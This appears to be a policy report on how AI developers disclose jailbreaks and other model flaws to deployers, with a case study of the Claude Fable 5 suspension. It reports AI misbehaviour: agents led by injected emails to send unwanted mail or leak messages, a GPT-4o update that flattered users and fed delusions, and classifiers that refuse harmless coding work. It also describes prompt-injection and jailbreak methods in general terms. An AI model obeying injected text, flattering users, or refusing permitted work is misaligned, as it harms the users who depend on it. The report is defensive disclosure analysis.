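The embargo is harder to design than the notice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave assume that a developer can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it, but Anthropic had only partial mitigations for the one it published in 2024. If secrecy lasted until every developer had a complete fix, the slowest could prolong it indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a better rule for confidentiality agreements, which would let a researcher describe the work in general terms after a fix or after a set period, but they don't specify the period. The 90 days customary for software would be a long time if attackers can assemble their own universal jailbreaks from public techniques.

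Jailbreaks are so abundant that an attacker who can't learn a secret one may use another, which weakens the case for hiding any one of them. Their abundance also gives developers more reason to share them with each other, because a classifier trained on many examples may stop unreported jailbreaks too.

A central collection would also be valuable to attackers. Longpre and colleagues warn about this risk, and their own system reduces it by leaving each report with the person who wrote it. A clearing house that hosted training data couldn't reduce the risk that way. Meserole argues that, for information-sharing in general, strengthening existing channels is faster and more effective than creating new institutions. The Forum already has the legal agreements and secure systems that a clearing house would need. But independent researchers can't submit jailbreaks to it as members do, and the companies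 whose safeguards fail control what it publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also have an interest, because Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and could win work from a clearing house.

Under the proposal, a firm that builds on a model would normally wait for the embargo to end, unless its supplier warned it sooner. A firm that uses a hosted model may lose little by waiting, but one that runs a downloaded copy has to install its own classifier, and it can't begin until someone tells it about the jailbreak.

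## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a hosted model from Anthropic, came to light in June 2026. Companies that used the model had no patch to install. The US government restricted it three days after its launch, and Anthropic switched it off for every customer. It returned about two and a half weeks later with a stricter safety classifier.

Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to everyone and had strong safeguards against being used to find and exploit flaws. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The times on 12 June come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Axios' *How Amazon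 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* and copies of two status notices.

| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models. |
| By 11 June | Amazon's researchers find a way past Fable 5's safeguards. |
| 11 June | Amazon tells senior US officials. |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | By Anthropic's account, officials give it 90 minutes to take both models down. |
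| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order. |
| 12 June, 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension. |
| 12 June, 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud business, AWS, tells its customers. |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5. |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls. |
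| 1 July | Fable 5 returns. |

Amazon's researchers had written prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The order didn't mention a repair. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. A Commerce Department undersecretary later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

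### Where the accounts differ

It isn't clear how Amazon's finding reached the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. It says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) had earlier cited a Politico source who said the government asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reports that at least five other companies, which it doesn't name, also called officials by Friday morning.

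Amazon has said only that governments often consult it about security risks. It did not confirm that it had tested the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. But Anthropic later credited the report to Amazon's researchers and reviewed it with the company, so there is little reason to doubt the tests took place.

Officials and Anthropic also disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic said the demand came suddenly, with no details of the threat. Another source, close to Anthropic, denied in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company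 had refused to resolve the problem.

The two versions may describe the same conversations. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor, which officials could easily have taken as a refusal. None of the published accounts gives the date when Amazon reported the finding to Anthropic. Anthropic had two days to start on a repair before the government demanded one if the report arrived on 10 June, but only hours if it arrived on 12 June.

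An administration official also complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic had acknowledged this possibility at launch, and it says the government had approved the release. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it suspects perfect jailbreak resistance "is not currently possible for any model provider". It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to monitor use so it could stop successful attacks quickly. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. If Anthropic is right, no developer can currently meet that standard.

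The evidence supports Anthropic's view of what Amazon had demonstrated. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, told Axios that its prompts were questions a normal defender would ask. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, but others agreed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, spoke with technical staff involved in the dispute and concluded that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised against the restrictions.

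These tests don't show what the same technique could have achieved against harder targets, which may have worried the government. The government may also have had another reason to act. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this with the company during the dispute.

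### Who knew and who could act

| Party | When it learned of the bypass | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | By 11 June | Tell Anthropic, or stop offering the model on its own cloud |
| Anthropic | On an unpublished date, from Amazon | Change the safeguards or withdraw the model |
| US government | 11 June | Ask for a repair or restrict the model |
| Google and Microsoft, which also sold the model | No public sign that they knew before 12 June | Stop offering the model |
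| Business customers | Evening of 12 June | Switch to another model |
| The public | Evening of 12 June | Very little |

Amazon had offered Fable 5 to AWS customers from launch (AWS, 2026). It had also invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. A company that sells a model is well placed to find its flaws, because it has skilled staff and a reason to test what its customers will run. But Amazon also stood to lose money as a seller and investor if Anthropic withdrew the model, though it might have gained as a developer of rival models. Nothing public suggests that either interest influenced Jassy.

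Amazon also seems to have kept offering the model after its chief executive warned the treasury secretary about it. The AWS notice of 12 June, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), gives Anthropic's request and the government's order as the reasons for cutting off access. Amazon may have thought the risk too small to justify acting alone, or may have left the decision to Anthropic.

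Amazon had found the flaw itself, and there is no sign that it had promised to keep it secret. A member of the linux-distros list, by contrast, would have broken the list's rules by taking an embargoed report to a government. Microsoft restricts some members of its programme because their government might pass a warning on, but in this case the government used the information itself. Nolan quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as warning that the order could discourage developers from being open with officials about their models.

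### No sign of notice to deployers

No public evidence shows that any deployer knew in advance that Fable 5 would go offline. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves the notice on Anthropic's status page at 8:50 p.m. AWS issued its notice 36 minutes later. GitHub, a Microsoft company, had offered Fable 5 in its coding assistant since launch day. It suspended the model "effective today" after Anthropic's announcement and apologised for the disruption (GitHub, 2026).

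Smaller deployers were slower to inform their customers. Netlify, which hosts websites and forwards its customers' requests to AI models, reported at 4:25 the next morning that requests to Fable 5 were failing. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) shows that Netlify marked the problem as resolved two days later, while the model was still unavailable everywhere. A customer who saw only that update might have switched back to Fable 5 too soon.

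Some large customers may have heard earlier through private phone calls, which these notices would not show. Amazon knew about the jailbreak but may not have expected the shutdown. Anthropic had nearly eight hours between the government's first demand and the notice on its status page. It spent much of that time trying to change officials' minds, and may have hoped to avoid a suspension.

A public notice issued as soon as the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. could have given customers about three hours to switch to another model. It wouldn't have needed a closed list, because attackers can't learn how a jailbreak works from the date and time of a shutdown. The main risk would have been people hurrying to misuse the model before the shutdown.

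### Repairing a hosted model

While Fable 5 was offline, nobody could use the jailbreak on it, so Anthropic and outside experts could discuss the flaw in general terms with little risk to the model's users or anyone else. A Linux distribution can't protect its customers this way because it can't switch off their computers. But the suspension affected legitimate users, including security staff who had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws. Moussouris called for the government to restore their access because defenders need to find the same bugs that attackers find.

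Anthropic then repaired the model centrally. Fable 5's safety classifiers were meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as writing ransomware, and risky professional work, such as developing exploits. They also blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls these extra blocks a safety margin, because a prompt that gets slightly past the classifiers should get only low-risk help. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique bypassed only these extra blocks.

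Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to review the report and train a new classifier to recognise the behaviour it described. If the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed with Anthropic that both were extremely strong.

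The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gives no figure for reworded versions. Even a small failure rate can matter if an attacker can keep trying. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 tries. Anthropic might notice the repeated attempts and close the account, though. It keeps Fable 5's prompts and answers for up to 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. Since the model had been public for only three days, Anthropic could probably also check whether anyone had used the technique before Amazon reported it.

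Anthropic didn't need a list of deployers to notify in advance to make this repair. Business customers had nothing to install, so telling some of them about the technique early would have raised the risk of a leak without protecting anyone sooner. Anthropic had to work with the three cloud providers that sold the model, but it already knew who they were. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirms that the model was back on Amazon's cloud on 1 July. A small firm that rented access there could get the repaired version at the same time as a large one.

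Customers needed to know how the repair would affect them, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In its documentation for Fable 5, AWS warns that the model refuses materially more requests than earlier Claude models and tells customers to build their software to handle refusals. AWS doesn't charge for a request that the safeguards block at the start, but if they stop an answer partway through, the customer pays for the text already produced.

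A small company that uses Fable 5 to repair bugs overnight might find in the morning that a change to the classifier has left half the jobs unfinished, with a bill for the incomplete answers. A public notice could tell the company when the change will happen and what kinds of request it affects, without describing the jailbreak. Anthropic's post of 30 June gave some of this information a day before the model returned. It warned that more coding requests would be blocked but did not estimate how many more.

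The false alarms also harm security. Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from finding bugs, since the bugs remain in the software even if a model won't point them out.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Much of the dispute was about whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawing the model, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates a jailbreak on four axes. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

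| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools. | The jailbreak gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts' work. |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability. | It works on many targets or kinds of attack. |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts. | It works on the first or second try. |
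| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. | It is public or very easy to find. |

The sum of the four scores determines a level from 0 to 4 (informational, low, medium, high or critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is level 0 regardless of its other scores. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two examples: a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is level 4, and getting a model to produce a database attack found in common tutorials is level 0.

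Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of Java software, to show how a jailbreak's rating depends on the date. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would be rated high because the attacker would gain a great deal. The same model behavior would be rated 0 today, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

By this reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would probably also be at level 0, since weaker models could match everything in the report. That result depends on which targets the testers try. A broad and easy jailbreak could score zero for capability gain if its finder had tested it only on simple flaws, and the scoring would stop before anyone considered its breadth. Graders therefore need to try the technique on harder problems before they score it.

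### Using a score to choose whom to warn

The draft doesn't say who should be told about a jailbreak at each level. Anthropic plans to start work on preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. A developer could also use the levels to decide whom to warn and how quickly. It might handle levels 0 and 1 in ordinary updates, but call the cloud companies and rival developers at once about anything at level 3 or 4.

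The level alone would be a poor guide, because it measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, not who can stop it. A developer might be able to block a critical jailbreak of a hosted model without customers' help, while a less severe jailbreak of a downloaded model might require action from thousands of firms. The scale also covers only jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks, so it wouldn't help a developer decide whom to tell about the email trick.

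A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets a discoverability score of zero, which is reasonable while it stays secret, but a leak could raise the score to its maximum overnight. If a developer had left deployers off its warning list because of the earlier, lower level, those deployers would hear of the jailbreak only when attackers did.

The draft's wording is also unclear about a common case, in which a technique is easy to find but the first person to find it is keeping it confidential. The draft gives the top score for ease of discovery and zero for confidentiality. Linux maintainers received several reports of the same bug within days, which suggests that ease should count for more. Otherwise, a developer could lower the severity rating of an obvious jailbreak by having its finder sign a confidentiality agreement.

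The draft treats the calculated level as a minimum, which graders may raise but not lower. One reason to raise it is that no mitigation will be available soon because the jailbreak exploits something fundamental about the model. If warnings depended on the level, raising it would make deployers more likely to get an early warning about such a weakness. They could then restrict the model in their products, much as Xen's members can prepare when the project warns them before a patch exists. But raising the level is optional, so the result depends on who does the grading.

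### Developers as judges of their own flaws

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but object to developers applying such standards to their own models without oversight. Developers advertise how well their models withstand testing, so admitting to a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. Most also keep their grading rules private, and a flaw that one company considers very serious might hardly interest another. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has contacts among developers but still finds that they dispute its severity ratings and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

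The dispute over Fable 5 gives some support to both sides. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to call the jailbreak minor, and the draft scale it published after the dispute would probably rate it that way. But the outside experts who examined the finding mostly agreed that it was minor. The government was not neutral either. It had already fallen out with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, though Sacks denied that this affected the decision.

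An independent opinion also carries less weight if one side picks the expert after the dispute has begun. When Anthropic brought in an outside specialist to assess Amazon's report, administration officials dismissed the person as a "radical Democrat". Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include each such case in published statistics. If the developer and the government had agreed on the expert beforehand, either would find it harder to reject an unwelcome answer.

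### Reporting and government access after the return

When the model returned, Anthropic opened its public channel for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The channel's terms are looser than those of Anthropic's programme covering chemical and biological weapons risks, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute to outside pressure, not a difference in risk.

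The government also obtained several promises. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, in which the department noted that Anthropic had agreed to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases". DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

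Anthropic set out its own version of these commitments on 30 June. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give selected government partners early access to the model and its safeguards. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and send them its threat reports before publication. It plans to take part in a government clearing house for vulnerabilities established by a presidential order of 2 June. Axios expects the clearing house to handle reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections, but questions whether the government still has enough cybersecurity staff to run it.

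Early access could make a repeat of June's events less disruptive, because a developer can delay a launch without taking a model away from people who already depend on it. But early access won't catch every flaw. The US and British governments and several private organisations had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and Amazon's researchers still found a way past them within about two days.

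These arrangements resemble a pre-notification list with the government as its only member. In its post, Anthropic makes no similar promise to tell business customers about a serious jailbreak or to notify them before it withdraws a model.

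## What deployers can do about prompt injection and downloaded weights

Companies that built products on Claude Fable 5 could not fix its jailbreak, because only Anthropic could change the model and its classifier. Deployers can do more about other flaws. The table compares what a deployer could do with a week's private warning of each kind of flaw. One row concerns serving software, which loads a model's weights and uses them to answer requests.

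| Flaw | What a deployer could do in the week | Who else would have to act | What the action would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Take away the assistant's power to send messages or read other mail, add a filter, and look for past attacks | Customers, who would have to approve messages themselves | That the feature has a problem, but not the wording of the attack |
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | Restrict who can use the model, or switch to another | The developer, which can block the jailbreak for everyone | Sudden refusals of prompts that used to work |
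| Jailbreak of an open-weight model | Put a classifier in front of its own copy | Every other service that runs the model | Which prompts the classifier blocks, if outsiders compare it with an unprotected copy |
| Behaviour planted in training | Stop using the model, or block the phrase that sets it off | The developer, which would have to supply clean weights | The model's withdrawal, though a blocked phrase is hard to guess |
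| Flaw in serving software | Test the patch, or switch off the faulty feature | The software's maintainers, who write the patch | Little on the deployer's own servers, but a patch sent to customers shows what changed |
| Ordinary error, such as excessive flattery | Warn users and check important answers | The developer, which can correct the model | Nothing that an attacker could use |

A deployer can protect its own customers from prompt injection whatever other firms do. It has much less control over the misuse of a jailbreak, because a user it blocks can use a model elsewhere.

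### Prompt injection has no complete fix

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on the agency's website on 8 December 2025. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. A programmer can stop it completely by passing the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as an instruction. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the deployer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next.

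Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to write malicious text, try it on a simulated agent and use the result to improve it. In one test, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI retrained the agent on such attacks and gave every Atlas user the new version.

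Specialists still describe prompt injection as unsolved. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, called it an "unresolved problem" in June. Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, quotes Mick McNeil, who runs the agent company Deliverance AI, as saying on 2 December that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". Companies rarely have a reason to understate their own products, but this admission also suits a supplier that wants its customers to be held responsible for any losses.

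However, the attacks have become much harder to carry out successfully. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one type succeeded more than 95% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on injections written by GPT-Red, a newer automated attacker. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases to prevent criminals from using it.

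Attacks hidden in material that an agent reads still work more often than attacks typed straight into a chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.77% for hidden attacks and about 0.05% for direct ones. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of hidden attacks (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026), so nearly 3 in 100 still succeeded.

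Willison describes a more encouraging test, in which people tried 6,000 times to get an email-reading agent to reveal a secret and failed every time. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit rules against obeying emails. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, because OpenAI trained its attackers for the task and tested them against many kinds of agent. Willison still advises against using such agents where an attack could do irreversible damage. Willison (2025) had earlier rejected the argument that a defence is good enough if it works 99% of the time, since a correct defence against SQL injection works every time.

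Criminals are also developing tools to target AI agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks the company has seen increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that people use on each other. An attack written as a plausible business letter is hard to filter. David C also warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

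An embargo on the email trick would therefore protect less than an embargo on a software flaw. It would hide one wording of the attack, but attackers may be able to write another, and the filter that cloud providers install during the embargo might not catch it.

### Taking away the power to send

Suppose the developer warns one of the 5,000 firms a week before publishing its advisory. The firm can change its assistant the same day so that it only drafts replies and the customer has to press "send". The malicious email may still fool the model, but the stranger receives private mail only if the customer approves a reply that contains it.

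If the assistant handles 2,000 messages a day and customers take 20 seconds to check each draft, together they will spend about 11 hours a day checking. The firm could use the rest of the week to build a restriction that takes less of their time. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that is reading someone's text should have no more access than that person has. While the assistant reads a stranger's email, it could see that email and the firm's standard answers, but none of the customer's other messages. Ordinary software would enforce the limit, so it would hold even if the model followed instructions in the email. Letting the assistant reply only to the sender of the original email would not work, since the sender is the attacker.

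The warning has to explain how the data gets out, because stopping an assistant from sending email may leave another route open. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a real assistant that could leak dozens of messages to an outsider when the user had asked only for a summary. The assistant's answer made the user's browser send the data to an outside web service, without the assistant sending an email.

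PromptArmor reported the flaw to Superhuman, the assistant's maker, on the night of Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and released its first repair on Tuesday. Repairs to other products and further findings took until 11 January, and PromptArmor published the next day, 38 days after its report. Disabling the features, the most urgent protection, took one working day. The remaining five weeks mattered for restoring them safely, and Superhuman's customers, who did not know about the flaw, had little they needed to do.

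A private warning doesn't protect users if the recipient dismisses it. On 24 December, PromptArmor reported a data leak in the AI features of Notion, a note-taking and office service. The report was acknowledged that day but closed as "non-applicable" five days later. PromptArmor sells monitoring for this kind of flaw, so it isn't a neutral judge of how serious the leak was. But if PromptArmor was right, Notion's customers could have learned that they needed to protect themselves only if the flaw was made public.

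Customers would notice that their assistant no longer sent mail, and the firm would have to explain why. It could say it had paused automatic sending for security work. An attacker who heard this would learn little, because OpenAI's December 2025 post had already described a hypothetical email that makes an agent forward tax documents. Unlike a filter, a missing permission gives attackers no clue about which wording works.

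A developer therefore doesn't need a closed list to get firms this protection. On Friday it could publicly advise all 5,000 firms to turn off automatic sending and limit what the assistant can read, while withholding the wording of the attack. Some firms would ignore the advice, and attackers would learn that email assistants had a new weakness. But firms with their own copies could protect themselves at once instead of waiting two weeks.

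A few companies would still benefit from being told the exact wording privately. The three cloud providers need examples to test the filter, and they could search their records for earlier attacks on the firms that rent from them. David C advises deployers to keep records of what the model read, wrote and tried to do, including failed attempts, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. A small firm with such records could check them when the developer publishes the wording.

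Developers can also give standing warnings about a weakness that will last for years. In February 2026, OpenAI added an "Elevated Risk" label to warn ChatGPT users before they take potentially dangerous actions such as opening external links, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). But deployers can't learn of a new attack from a standing warning, and users may stop reading it.

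### Whom to warn about downloaded weights

The developer of an open-weight model often can't contact the firms that hold copies, but it can warn the intermediary companies.

The platform that hosts a model's weights for download can replace the file and put a notice on the model's page. If it requires users to log in, it may also be able to email those who downloaded the old version. But some firms will have got their copy elsewhere or will be using a version that another company adapted and renamed, so these notices may not reach them.

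Cloud companies that rent out the open-weight model know their customers and control the machines, so they can install corrected weights or a classifier for every customer. Makers of serving software could add a filter or a warning to their next release, which would also protect firms that neither the developer nor a cloud company knows about. But open source projects publish their code, so attackers could read the filter as soon as it appeared, and many firms would be slow to update.

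Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 firms run their own copies and the hosting platform has email addresses for 1,200 of them. A confidential message to 1,200 firms would probably leak soon, and the other 800 would not receive it. The developer would do better to tell the platform and the cloud companies first, give them the few days they need to prepare, and then publish an advisory for everybody. Only a handful of organisations would need to keep the secret. The early warning would help them only if they had something to prepare, such as corrected weights or a filter.

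### Patches for the surrounding software

Flaws in serving software are ordinary programming errors, so firms with their own copies of a model can eventually install a complete fix. vLLM, an open source program for running language models, has used private warnings since August 2025. *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) limited the warning list at that time to distributors of open source operating systems.

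A copy of vLLM's policy on GitHub has broader terms. Organisations that either distribute or use vLLM can apply if they meet one of three conditions:

- They run it on a substantial scale.
- They have an established security team and thorough compliance procedures.
- They contribute regularly to the project.

Members get a private email, usually a few days before a release that fixes a flaw of at least moderate severity. The project considers each application separately and may remove a member that releases a fix or any other information early. Under these terms, a three-person company that runs vLLM for a few customers would probably have to contribute code to get a warning. Xen dropped a similar preference for large hosts in 2013.

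The small company's disadvantage usually lasts only those few days. vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* commits the project to keeping the time between any public information and the corrected release as short as possible, but the project doesn't always succeed. In May 2026, Red Hat (2026) recorded a vLLM flaw that let a remote attacker disrupt the service. An exploit was already public, but the project had not yet accepted the proposed fix.

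An advisory about software can also be more precise than one about a model's behaviour. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) concerned a flaw in one optional way of running a model across several machines. Red Hat could tell customers that its default settings were safe, so a firm could check its configuration to see whether it was exposed. A developer can seldom give such a clear answer about a jailbreak.

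### The LiteLLM flaw

LiteLLM is a gateway that lets a company's programs reach more than 100 model providers. It stores the access keys for those providers, which makes it attractive to attackers. In February 2026 the security company X41 D-Sec found that a logged-in user could run any code on LiteLLM's server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) adds that in default configurations the attacker would need an administrator's credential.

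Most of the dates below come from X41 D-Sec's *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* (2026), and the date of the fix comes from Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 February | X41 D-Sec finds the flaw. |
| 18 February | LiteLLM's makers estimate a fix by the end of the following week. |
| 24 March | An urgent reminder to their technical contact bounces. |
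| 25 March | X41 D-Sec tells the linux-distros list. |
| 6 April | LiteLLM's makers ask X41 D-Sec to submit the report again through GitHub. |
| 8 April | The embargo reaches its limit, and X41 D-Sec publishes without a patch. |
| 15 April | LiteLLM's makers release the fix. |

The private warning probably protected few users directly, because members of linux-distros supply operating systems, while many companies get LiteLLM straight from its makers. But the list's rules set a firm deadline for a supplier that had missed its own estimate by nearly six weeks. Openwall lists "as fast as possible" as the planned publication date and 14.41 days as the length of the embargo. Seven weeks of private contact had not produced a fix. One appeared a week after publication, though nobody has shown that publication caused it.

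During that week, LiteLLM's users were in much the same position as firms with an unpatchable model weakness. They could block access to the faulty function, limit who held the administrator's key, keep the management pages off the public internet and run the program with fewer rights. X41 D-Sec's website listed these mitigations, but the copy of the advisory sent to oss-security omitted them, apparently by accident. Solar Designer posted them there about a day later. The website also carried a working exploit, so the omission could have left the list's readers without defences they urgently needed.

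Zenity Labs' decoy servers, which record attacks, received their first probes for this flaw on 15 April, the day of the fix, and had received 569 requests by 24 May. The attackers tried 47 guessed keys, including LiteLLM's own example key, so firms with a strong key had already blocked this route. The decoys cover only a small part of the internet, so attacks could have gone unrecorded during the week without a patch.

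The repair shows why software is easier to fix than a model. LiteLLM had tried to make users' code safe by rejecting forbidden words, but X41 D-Sec found ways around them. The fix replaced the word list with an environment that restricts what the code can do. David C objects to lists of forbidden phrases in prompts for the same reason, but nobody knows how to build an equivalent restriction into a language model, so the deployer has to impose it from outside, for example by removing the assistant's access to other mail.

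### The weakest deployer

Suppose a jailbreak makes the developer's open-weight model give instructions for making a poison. The three clouds handle 90% of requests to the model, and 20 small services handle the rest. The developer warns the clouds in confidence, and they install a classifier that stops the jailbreak completely. Someone who wants the instructions can still get them through any of the 20 small services, so the warning may prevent much less than 90% of the misuse.

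Some people would give up, because opening another account takes time and sometimes money, and a casual user may not know which services run the same model. A cloud company might also notice the attempt and report it. But people determined to cause serious harm are the most likely to keep looking. They can also download the model and run it without any classifier.

The problem is smaller when only the developer can supply a model, because the developer can apply a new classifier everywhere at once. Users can still switch to a rival's model that is easier to jailbreak, as some were in FAR.AI's tests.

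Warning the large deployers of an open-weight model about a jailbreak would do little to stop the worst misuse, though it would keep their own services from being used for it. Keeping the prompt secret does more, until other people find it. This is a reason to prefer a public notice that the weakness exists, without the prompt, over early access for a few large companies.

With prompt injection, by contrast, each deployer that acts protects its own customers, because the attacker needs to reach a particular victim's data. If a law firm's assistant runs on a protected cloud, an attacker who wants that firm's mail gains nothing from finding an unprotected assistant at another company.

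The same is true when attackers write to everyone. Suppose an attacker sends the malicious email to 100,000 people with vulnerable assistants, and cloud providers have protected 60,000 of them. The attack can then work on only the other 40,000. Those people are hardly worse off because the others are protected, since extra emails cost almost nothing and the attacker would have written to them anyway. But an attacker who prepares each message by hand might concentrate on the unprotected people, and the most effective attacks may well need that kind of preparation.

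The weakest deployer can matter in prompt injection too if several people hold the same information. The law firm may have sent a confidential contract to a client whose accountant has a copy and uses an unprotected assistant. An attacker who wants only that contract can target the accountant. Large companies on a private list therefore have their own reason to want small firms warned soon.

### An update that flattered users

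Some flaws are of no use to attackers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. It validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reports that users complained widely and that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a statement on 29 April and a longer explanation on 2 May.

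A confidential warning to large customers would have protected nobody. Users were already discussing the flaw, and no outsider could have used the details to attack them. But users who were warned could have treated the model's praise with suspicion or asked someone else before making an important decision.

Many of them might not have noticed the problem on their own. In OpenAI's pre-release trial, the small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The people most misled by a flattering model are probably among the least likely to report it, so complaints can't replace a notice from the developer.

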